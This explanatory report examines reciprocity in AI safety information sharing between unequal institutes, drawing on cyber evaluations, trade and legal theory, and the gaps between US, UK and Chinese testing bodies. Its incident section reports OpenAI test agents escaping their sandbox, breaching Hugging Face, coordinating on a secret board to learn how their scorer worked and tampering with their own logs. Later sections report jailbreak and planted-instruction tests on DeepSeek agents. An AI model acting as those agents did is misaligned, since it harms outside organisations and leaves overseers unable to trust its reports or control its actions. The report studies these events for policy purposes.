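# Reciprocity in International AI Safety Information Sharing Between Unequal Institutions

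## What AI safety institutions exchange, and through which channels

In international AI safety information sharing, governments, public testing institutes and AI companies in different countries exchange knowledge about the dangers of advanced AI. This knowledge consists of evaluation results, incident data and safety research. Evaluation results are what tests of an AI model found about its dangerous abilities, its behaviour or its safeguards. Incident data describe events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or unauthorised action. Safety research covers methods for testing models and making them less dangerous. Some parties have a great deal of all three and others have almost none, which makes reciprocity, or giving something back for what one receives, harder to arrange than it would be between equals.

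Private companies hold most first-hand knowledge because they build the models, run them on their own computers and keep the logs. In the United States these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; in China they include Z.ai. The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the federal standards agency NIST that evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in line with President Trump's order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" for AI (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's body for evaluating risks from advanced AI. China's nearest counterpart is the China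 AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a loose coalition of universities, research institutes and state-linked agencies formed in February 2025. Concordia AI is a Beijing-registered social enterprise that produces research with institutions on both sides. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) briefly describes both Chinese bodies.

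### Evaluation results

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI had early access to it. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute's verdict carried weight because it had run the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023 and could compare the new model's results directly with earlier ones.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, reports two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because these tasks test one skill at a time, the institute also built simulated networks, or cyber ranges, in which a model has to string many steps together. One range,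 "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the office-IT section.

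The test conditions matter as much as the scores. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. But each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and performance was still climbing at that limit, so a richer attacker might do better. A foreign institute that received only the figure "3 in 10", without these conditions, could easily misread it in either direction.

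Anthropic held the model first, and the institute could test it only because it had access. Outsiders without access cannot repeat the tests. Anyone can test an open-weight model, however, because its developer publishes the parameters. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, and CAISI then assessed it. Any institute with enough computing power can run its own tests and see whether it agrees with CAISI's assessment.

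Evaluation results go out of date quickly. About a month after its first tests, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able models given ten attempts each would differ by that much roughly three times in ten. The success on "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, a rate that multiplies capability nearly sixfold in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newest models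 exceeded even the faster estimate, although nobody yet knows whether that was a new trend or a single jump. A partner who receives a result six months late therefore learns more about past models than about current ones.

### Incident data

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber-attack problems. The break-in helps show what an incident report has to contain, because for several days Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the facts and didn't know it.

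Hugging Face was the first to report the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model was behind the attack. It considered a jailbroken hosted model and an unrestricted open-weight model, but neither possibility was correct. Commercial models refused to process the real attack commands in the log, so the company analysed it with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

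OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July and publicly took responsibility the next day. This chronology comes from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk by OpenAI staff that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

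OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and extended it a week later. It released a 37-page technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company acknowledged in the report that it had missed several warning signs. On the same day, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Together, these documents show what information each party could supply.

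| What others needed to know | Who could supply it | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| How the intruder got in and what it reached | Hugging Face | Two flaws in the handling of datasets; some internal datasets and several credentials |
| Which models, with which safeguards | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with their refusals of cyber requests turned down for the test |
| How they reached the internet | OpenAI | A previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a piece of software that stores code packages |
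| Who else the agents touched | OpenAI | Four accounts on four other services in this incident |
| How many agents, and what they wanted | METR and Redwood | About 700 of some 1,200 agents on a secret message board joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's scorer worked |
| What the developer overlooked | OpenAI | Earlier signs of agents exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments |

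The entry on the agents' goal shows why an outside check is worthwhile. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had sought the test solutions. In August, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already fabricate an acceptable answer to any task but had no way to make it appear honestly obtained to the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and they also tampered with logs of their own actions. A laboratory acting on the July account would secure its answer keys, but the August account suggests fixing the scorer and the logs instead.

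METR and Redwood could reach this finding only because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written-out reasoning. But OpenAI limited their brief to 7–13 July, although the activities leading up to the breach had started in May. OpenAI's own report also left out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. Forlini asked about the prompt and got no reply.

Warnings about specific threats lose value faster than lessons about how agents behave. A warning about a stolen credential is useful only until its owner cancels it, and a warning about an unknown flaw only until the vendor and its customers have patched it. Delays of days therefore matter, and OpenAI's public statement came eight days after the attack ended. Lessons about behaviour can still help anyone running similar tests a year later. For example, OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when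 they had a great deal of time and computation for a task that might be impossible; 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%.

### Safety research

Anthropic has developed a mitigation method with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that deals with nuclear weapons and proliferation. Since April 2024, the NNSA and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic and the NNSA used that work to build classifiers, which are programs that sort dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In October 2026, the data company Scale published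 a testing method, the DualChem benchmark, through a partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

The company is not always the first or only holder of this kind of information. The nuclear classifiers required both Anthropic's model and the government's knowledge of weapons, so neither side could have built them alone. This kind is easier to check than the other two, because a developer that receives the method can build its own classifier and count the mistakes. But the developer presumably can't check the classified judgement about which questions are dangerous, and a foreign developer would have to accept that judgement on trust or not use it.

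Methods keep their value longest because a recipient can apply them to models that don't exist yet, but they too become outdated. The AI Security Institute expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and it plans new ones with monitoring and real-time incident response. Two years before the Mythos tests, the best models could barely complete the institute's beginner-level tasks.

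### The channels

A government dialogue is a meeting where officials exchange views about risk more than data. An incident line is a standing contact for urgent warnings about a particular event. After the US-China summit of September 2026, the White House separately listed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the incident channel was still under development in mid-November. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for such a line to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a reporting threshold, the level of seriousness above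 which one must notify the other.

Two testing institutes can also deal with each other directly by signing a memorandum, which is not a treaty but sets out what they intend to exchange, such as results, test methods or staff visits. CAISI has comparable agreements with companies. In May 2026, NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing models before release. These domestic agreements support international exchange because an institute cannot share results for a model it was never able to test. Institutes can also exchange information through multi-country networks. The main one grew out of the first global AI summit in 2023 and has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025.

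Companies share information with each other through industry agreements, such as the Frontier Model Forum's. These agreements suit information that every company can use but that gives none a competitive advantage, such as a method for blocking questions about nuclear weapons.

The last channel is unofficial expert talks, which diplomats call Track II, where scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds on AI since October 2019, funded by private foundations, and have produced a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from both countries, who agreed in Beijing in March 2024 on five "red lines" that AI development should not cross, including systems that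 copy themselves without human control. These talks have continued through considerable political trouble, which China Focus attributes partly to their independence from government money and sponsorship. The drawback of that independence is that no mechanism brings the glossary's definitions into NIST's standards work, although the glossary is more precise than anything the US government has written on the subject. Track II is well suited to research and vocabulary, but it works poorly for new test results, which the participants seldom own, and is too slow for urgent warnings.

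The Hugging Face case went through none of these channels. The facts were shared through a public blog post and a customer's enquiry. That worked tolerably between two companies that already did business with each other, but it would be unreliable across a border. Countries do need a reliable way to share such information. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

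All of these channels depend on consent. CAISI is neither a regulator nor a licensing body, and Asia Society describes all of CAISI's arrangements with the leading laboratories as voluntary. There is even less authority at the international level, since AI has no counterpart to the World Health Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and even those bodies have little power to compel anyone. If UK AISI sent a partner institute abroad the full set-up behind its Mythos tests, the partner might send nothing back, either because it has no access to a comparable model or because its government prefers to keep what it knows. UK AISI might not be able to tell which reason applied. Britain could complain or stop sending information, but no authority above both countries could order the partner to reciprocate.

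## What reciprocity means in an exchange of information

If Britain complained that a partner had sent nothing back for its Mythos test set-up, it would be assuming that the partner owed it something in return. But people mean several different things by reciprocity. Later writers on international relations mostly start from the political scientist Robert Keohane's *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), which begins with the lack of a common authority over governments. Governments still cooperate to some extent, but their cooperation has to be compatible with each looking after itself.

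### Contingency and rough equivalence

*Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order* (Peeler 2018) quotes Keohane's definition of reciprocity as exchanges of roughly equivalent value in which each party acts according to what the others did before, answering good with good and bad with bad. The definition combines contingency and equivalence. Contingency means that one side's sharing depends on what the other side has done. Equivalence is the standard the parties use to judge whether a return matches what they gave.

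Contingency depends on what each institute would have done if the other had acted differently, so a record of past exchanges may not reveal it. Suppose two institutes have sent each other a report every month for two years. Each might stop if the other did, or both might continue regardless. The record looks the same in both cases until one institute misses a month or announces the rule it follows.

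Exchanges are only roughly equivalent even in trade and arms control, where one country cuts a tariff or scraps missiles because another has done so. But negotiators can at least compare tariff rates and warhead counts. Two evaluation reports have no common unit, and comparing them by length, cost or usefulness may give three different results.

The two elements need not be equally strict. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002), a study of Russian-American relations from 1947 to 1997, distinguishes four patterns of reciprocity. In two of them the exchange is plainly unbalanced in either value or timing, yet both sides may find it satisfactory. Between testing institutes, the four patterns might look like this:

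| | Each step waits for the other side's step | Timing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Values match** | One report for one report, in turn | Equal totals over a year, in any order |
| **Values do not match** | Ten reports a year for one, with the next ten held back until the one arrives | Each sends what it has, when it has it |

Reciprocity is not always equality, as the anthropologist Marcel Mauss wrote (quoted in Ramel, 2018, *How to understand international society differently*). An institute with little information to offer will seldom return as much value as it receives. Keohane discussed a similar puzzle about patrons and clients, where goods sometimes flow mainly to the weaker party. In social exchange theory, which explains social relations as trades of favours, the client gives political deference in return, which the patron can later turn into material gain. A large institute might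 likewise give away reports and be content if smaller ones adopted its test methods.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Keohane divided reciprocity into two kinds. In specific reciprocity, named parties exchange items of roughly equal worth, and each party owes a return for each contribution it receives. In diffuse reciprocity, a party follows a general norm of contributing to a group, without expecting a matching return from any one member.

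Trade policy offers an example of each. Until 1923 the United States generally extended a tariff cut to a third country only if that country made a concession in return. Under the unconditional most-favoured-nation rule, which Peeler gives as an example of diffuse reciprocity, a cut offered to one member automatically goes to all of them. In a network of institutes, members could bargain in pairs over each test method, or any method given to one member could go to all of them.

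Cooperation under diffuse reciprocity is still conditional. Keohane wrote in a footnote that it depends on the group continuing to function rather than on what any particular member does. A member may tolerate one silent colleague for years but leave once most of the others have stopped contributing.

According to the abstract of Keohane's article (International Organization, 1986), neither specific nor diffuse reciprocity is a perfect formula for cooperation. Specific reciprocity protects a giver from exploitation, but the parties may disagree about what a return is worth, and each may then retaliate for what it sees as the other's cheating. Diffuse reciprocity spares the parties from tracking each exchange, but it lets members take without giving. *Social exchange theory*, an article on negotiation between states, adds that precise terms of exchange make misunderstandings less likely but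 also discourage the parties from exploring what else they could do together.

Help can also come back through a third party. Simpson, Harrell and colleagues (2017), in *Roots of reciprocity*, distinguish two ways this happens. If Britain helps Kenya, Kenya may then help Singapore, perhaps out of gratitude. Japan may also help Britain because Britain has a reputation for helping others. Reputation has this effect only if members can see who has contributed, so it would matter little in a network that keeps its exchanges confidential.

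### Reciprocity as a norm

Keohane wanted an account of reciprocity that self-interested states could follow. Alvin Gouldner's sociology paper *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960) had already distinguished the pattern of mutually dependent exchange from the folk belief that people return favours and from the moral norm that they should. The norm requires people to help, and not to injure, those who have helped them. Gouldner suggested that it is part of moral codes everywhere. If he was right, a partner could owe Britain something even though Britain had no way to punish it.

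Gouldner did not apply the norm of reciprocity in full to people who cannot give anything back, such as young children. He later argued that societies also need a norm of beneficence, under which people help those in need regardless of what they can give in return. Helping an institute that has no access to any advanced model might fall under beneficence instead. Philosophers also disagree about whether people owe a return for every good they receive or only for those they invited (*Reciprocity*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). If Britain sent its set-up unasked, it would have a weaker claim to a return.

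The sociologist Peter Blau refused to call reciprocity a norm because he took norms to be moral codes that override self-interest. Keohane replied that a norm can simply be a standard of behaviour, and that even egoists can follow some standards. By Keohane's definition, an institute that returns favours only to protect its reputation is still following a norm.

Officials may feel the moral obligation only weakly. In experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), participants felt less obliged to return favours at work than in private life, and calculated more carefully whether the other person would be useful later. The participants were individuals, so the result applies only loosely to institutes. Reciprocal strategies for states do well in games and simulations, but Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, cite Dina Zinnes's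 1980 objection that the evidence of states actually using them is mixed.

The norm can also work against weak parties. Komter (2014), in *Idealized versus Real-Life Reciprocity*, notes that people who can give little receive less than those who can give a lot. An institute that joined an exchange because it lacked test results could be excluded for the same reason.

### Mutual benefit, parallel action, transparency and one-off bargains

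Sharing can benefit both sides without being reciprocal. Each of the invented examples below has one of Keohane's two elements and lacks the other.

| Relation | Example | Contingency | Rough equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual benefit: both sides gain | A large institute lends a small one its test computers for as long as the small one reports software faults. The small one saves months of work; the large one gets a few corrections. | Yes | No |
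| Parallel action: both do the same thing for their own reasons | After separate scandals, two governments each make their developers report serious incidents. | No | Yes |
| Transparency: anyone can see the information | An institute publishes full test reports for as long as a foreign institute publishes a one-page summary each year. | Yes | No |
| One-off bargain: a single agreed swap | Two institutes hand each other a set of tests at a signing ceremony and never deal again. | No | Yes |

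Transparency usually has neither element. Hugging Face's public account of the July break-in was available to everyone, including companies that had never disclosed anything. Parallel action can also include sharing. In what the China specialist Matt Sheehan calls "safety in parallel", each country acts on AI safety for its own reasons and shares what it learns without a bargain.

A one-off bargain is not specific reciprocity in Keohane's sense, which requires each side's actions to depend on the other's earlier conduct. This case is less obvious than the others because the two promises do depend on each other. Lewinsohn's *Paid on Both Sides* describes an ordinary quid pro quo as one in which each party's willingness to perform depends on the other's. But when the institutes swap tests at the ceremony, neither has done anything yet for the other to respond to, and afterwards neither can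 answer a poor set of tests by sending a worse one. If one institute delivered a week before the other, only the later delivery would respond to earlier conduct. If the institutes repeated the swap every year and each checked the last delivery before making the next, they would have specific reciprocity.

### What is peculiar to information

An institute that shares a test method still has the method, unlike a country that gives away grain. It can share the method with nine more institutes for little more than the effort of explaining it, though it may lose the advantage of being the only one to know it. What the giver spends or loses can therefore be very different from what the recipient gains. For example, if a method took 200 working days to develop and saves each of ten recipients 150 days, the recipients save 1,500 days in total.

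The recipient also has trouble judging what it is about to receive. Arrow's paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is that a buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it without paying. If an institute offers a partner a method for bypassing a model's safeguards, the partner can't tell whether it already knows the method unless the institute describes it, and a full description reveals the method.

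The paradox applies less to evaluation results because they can be shared in parts. An institute can reveal a model's score and withhold the test set-up, which the partner will still want. Warnings about software flaws are harder to share in part, since a skilled attacker can work out where to look from just the name of the affected product. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that in any step-by-step exchange, whoever moves first risks exploitation and has to trust the other side.

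Information can't be taken back either, whereas a government can restore a tariff it has cut. If Britain sends a report every month and the partner stops replying after the third, Britain can withhold the fourth but cannot recover the first three. Retaliating therefore means withholding future information, which threatens a partner only if it expects Britain to have something it will want.

Finally, when a partner reports no incidents, it may be hiding one, may have had none, or may not know that it had one. Trading partners can see a new tariff at the border, but an unreported incident may leave no trace abroad. If OpenAI had promised to warn a foreign institute about incidents, its silence in the days after the Hugging Face attack would have been honest, because it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. If the institute had responded by withholding its own reports, it would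 have punished OpenAI for ignorance.

### Reciprocity in international law

Lawyers use "reciprocity" more narrowly. Whelan's *Reciprocity in Public International Law* defines it as the legal interdependence of the corresponding rights and obligations that states owe one another. Peeler distinguishes this legal reciprocity, under which treaty members owe the treaty's duties only to each other, from strategic reciprocity, in which a state keeps complying only if its partner does. International law permits strategic reciprocity within limits, mainly by two routes.

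One response to a breach is to suspend the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows a party to a two-sided treaty to suspend or end it if the other commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If a treaty required Britain and Japan to report serious AI incidents to each other within 72 hours, a report two hours late would hardly be a material breach, but deliberately hiding an incident probably would be. If a treaty has many members, the other parties can suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach especially affects can suspend it between itself and the offender.

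The second route is a countermeasure, a proportionate breach of a state's own duty to bring another state that broke its duty back into compliance. Unlike suspension, which releases a state from its duty for a time, a countermeasure breaches a duty that remains in force, but the law excuses the breach. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the injured state must first call on the other to comply, should choose a reversible measure, and must stop once the other complies. Whelan notes that the drafters firmly rejected punishment as an aim. Withholding information fits these rules fairly well because a state can deliver the information later, although a late warning may be worthless. The United States described its withholding of nuclear data from Russia under the New START treaty in 2023 as a countermeasure.

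A state can't justify breaking an agreement by citing just any past breach by the other side. In 2008 Greece broke a 1995 agreement with Macedonia by objecting to its entry into NATO, and defended itself partly by citing Macedonian breaches. In 2011 the International Court of Justice found only one such breach, the use of a disputed symbol, which had ended in 2004. Greece failed to show that its objection four years later was a response to it. AI safety has very weak institutions, and Judge Bruno Simma observed in a separate opinion in the case, quoted by Whelan, that direct reciprocity plays a larger part where a legal order has weaker institutions.

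Some duties still bind a state after another state has broken them. If one state tortures prisoners, its neighbours may not torture that state's citizens in reply. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties exempts provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties from its rule allowing suspension or termination after a breach, and countermeasures may not violate fundamental human rights. One reason is that the victims would suffer for a breach they did not commit. Another is that a state owes such a duty to all states, so it cannot stop performing it for the offender without also breaching its duty to the others.

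Whelan argues that reciprocity still shapes how states deal with one another over duties owed to all, contrary to the common view that it has no place wherever the whole international community has an interest. She places its limit at duties that states owe to individuals, who are not their legal equals. Reciprocity is also disputed politically. According to Duck of Minerva's *Reciprocity and International Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross categorically rejects it as a way to enforce the laws of war, while others have argued for denying Geneva Convention protections to militants who scorn the conventions.

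A future AI treaty might contain both kinds of duty. If it required every state to keep AI agents under test off outside networks, one state's failure to do so would not entitle another to connect its own agents, because hospitals and companies in third countries could be harmed. If the treaty also required a state to send test results to a named partner, and that partner failed to meet its own obligations, the state could withhold the results from that partner alone.

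An institute that exchanges results under a memorandum can stop sending reports without breaching a treaty obligation, so it doesn't need to invoke the rules on suspension or countermeasures. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion.

### Four cases

Take two invented institutes, Alder, which is large, and Birch, which is small.

Each quarter, Alder and Birch each send the other a full report on one model. In the third quarter Birch sends only a summary, so Alder sends only a summary in the fourth, and in the fifth both return to full reports. This is specific reciprocity because the returns are roughly equal and Alder's sharing depends on Birch's, as the third and fourth quarters show.

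Suppose two institutions, Alder and Birch, each publish every report they write, in similar numbers and detail, and neither watches what the other publishes. This isn't reciprocity, because Alder would keep publishing even if Birch stopped. It would count as diffuse reciprocity only if both belonged to a group with a norm of publishing and would stop once the other members had largely stopped.

Alder sends Birch ten reports a year on models that Birch cannot access. Birch sends one, on how those models behave in its national language, which nobody at Alder speaks. Alder would stop if Birch did, so the exchange is clearly contingent, but it is less clear whether the reports are equivalent. The exchange fails Keohane's definition if equivalence is measured by the number of reports, but it may pass if measured by usefulness to Alder. It counts as reciprocity if both institutes accept the one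 report as a fair return for the ten.

Suppose one institute, Alder, warns another, Birch, about a flaw in a testing tool without being asked. Birch thanks Alder but sends nothing for eight months. It then discovers a stolen Alder password and warns Alder the same day. The two warnings are of similar worth, and the delay alone doesn't rule out reciprocity, since Birch may have had nothing to report. Birch's warning is reciprocity of the kind Gouldner described if Birch sent it because Alder had helped, but it is simply good practice if Birch would have warned any institute in the same position. Alder can't tell from the message which explanation is correct.

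## How the institutions are unequal

The invented institutes Alder and Birch differed mainly in size. Real institutes differ in at least five ways that affect an exchange: what they know, how much money and staff they have, whether the law lets them demand information from companies, whether they can test the other side's models, and how much harm an AI failure could do to their country. An institute can be well ahead in one way and behind in another, so it is often unclear which partner is stronger.

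### Knowledge, money and staff

Which way information flows depends mostly on which institution knows more. Sheehan notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that technical research on the safety of the most advanced models is well established in the United States but newer in China. By May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 model evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. A partner with little experience has less to share in return and may misjudge what it receives.

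Money and staff affect how much use a partner can make of a result. Ten attempts at the range "The Last Ones", with 100 million tokens each, use up to a billion tokens. That would cost at most about $3,500 at the prices listed in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. A poor institute that had the range could afford to run the test on that model, but it would also need specialists to maintain the range and work out what the model had done. Specialists are probably harder to get than the tokens.

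The United States has the leading AI companies, but its testing center, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This turnover is bad for informal exchange because a new director may not know what a partner sent last year or what the center promised in return.

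The table compares CAISI and UK AISI with CnAISDA and India's institute, which is included as an example from a lower-income country. "Not found" means that no reliable figure turned up, though the institute may well publish one.

| | CAISI (US) | UK AISI | CnAISDA (China) | AI Safety Institute (India) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual budget** | $10 million | About $80 million, worked out from the American figure | Not found | Not found |
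| **Staff** | Number not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| **Legal status** | Unit of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Government institute | Network of existing institutions; not a government agency | Network of research institutions under a government programme |
| **Tests models itself** | Yes | Yes | No, but several members do | Not found |
| **Power over companies** | None; all agreements are voluntary | Not found; it tested Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access | Not found | Not found |

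CAISI may gain a firmer legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the US House science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write the center into law.

### Legal power and the expertise-authority gap

Because CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, it could promise to tell Britain only about serious incidents that American laboratories chose to report to it.

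This dependence remains under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release their most advanced models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release so that security agencies, working with CAISI, can test a model's cyber abilities against a classified benchmark. The order also lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). An American tester may therefore need an intelligence agency's consent to share a result that would help a foreign partner.

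Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the wider problem that a state's best model testers lack the power to decide and its decision-makers cannot test models themselves. Its July 2026 briefing lists five functions a government needs for this work: technical evaluation, national-security review, judgement about the effects on industry, diplomacy and political approval. No agency in either country combines all five.

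In the United States, CAISI has the most expertise in testing advanced models, but it can only make recommendations. The NSA and the cyber agencies have more authority and know a lot about network attacks, but they are less able to judge how a model behaves or how the conditions of its release change the risk. The Energy Department's nuclear experts also test models, but only for particular dangers. The AI dialogue with China grew out of trade negotiations that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads. He is close to the president, but his department has little experience with AI and his staff is small.

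China divides its powers differently. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, clears generative AI services through a filing system and requires developers of large language models to undergo security assessments. The industry ministry handles technical standards, and the police and intelligence ministries deal with cyber threats. The foreign ministry represents China in talks but lacks the technical staff and rank to direct the others. Technical institutes can test models but cannot set national-security priorities, and they don't appear to have CAISI's working relationships with security agencies. Asia Society concludes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced ("frontier") models.

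Suppose a Chinese laboratory found a new way models could help someone make a pathogen and wanted to exchange information about it with CAISI. The laboratory's scientists could explain the finding but would presumably need permission to send it. Foreign ministry officials could arrange the conversation but couldn't judge whether CAISI's answer was useful. CAISI's staff could judge the finding but might have to ask other agencies before replying. The exchange could easily fail even if everyone involved wanted it to succeed.

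In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. NIST still published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, but by November the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. The halt matters most to countries without an agreement with CAISI, since its public reports were probably all they received from it.

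Asia Society argues that this shortage of capable institutions may limit US-China cooperation more immediately than mistrust does. It cites the Geneva talks of May 2024, where the two delegations were badly matched and which did not continue after the American administration changed. This is fairly weak evidence, because a new president might have dropped the talks even if his predecessor had staffed them well. CAISI also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with UK AISI in July 2026 despite CAISI's limited authority. The gap seems to do less damage between friendly governments, whose testers are already allowed to talk to each other.

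### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without asking their developers. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

The first major report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they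 were working on. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

These findings could help anyone who uses DeepSeek, including people in China, but the politics around the report made them harder to accept. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominated. The report also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, but its key findings include no matching measure of American government narratives. A Chinese official could reasonably see the whole report as an advertisement, even though the jailbreaking result is easy to check. Asia Society also thinks CAISI's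 link to sometimes politicised assessments makes it an awkward diplomatic counterpart.

CAISI's later work was more measured. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025 but still trailed the leading American ones. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

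That estimate rests on a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

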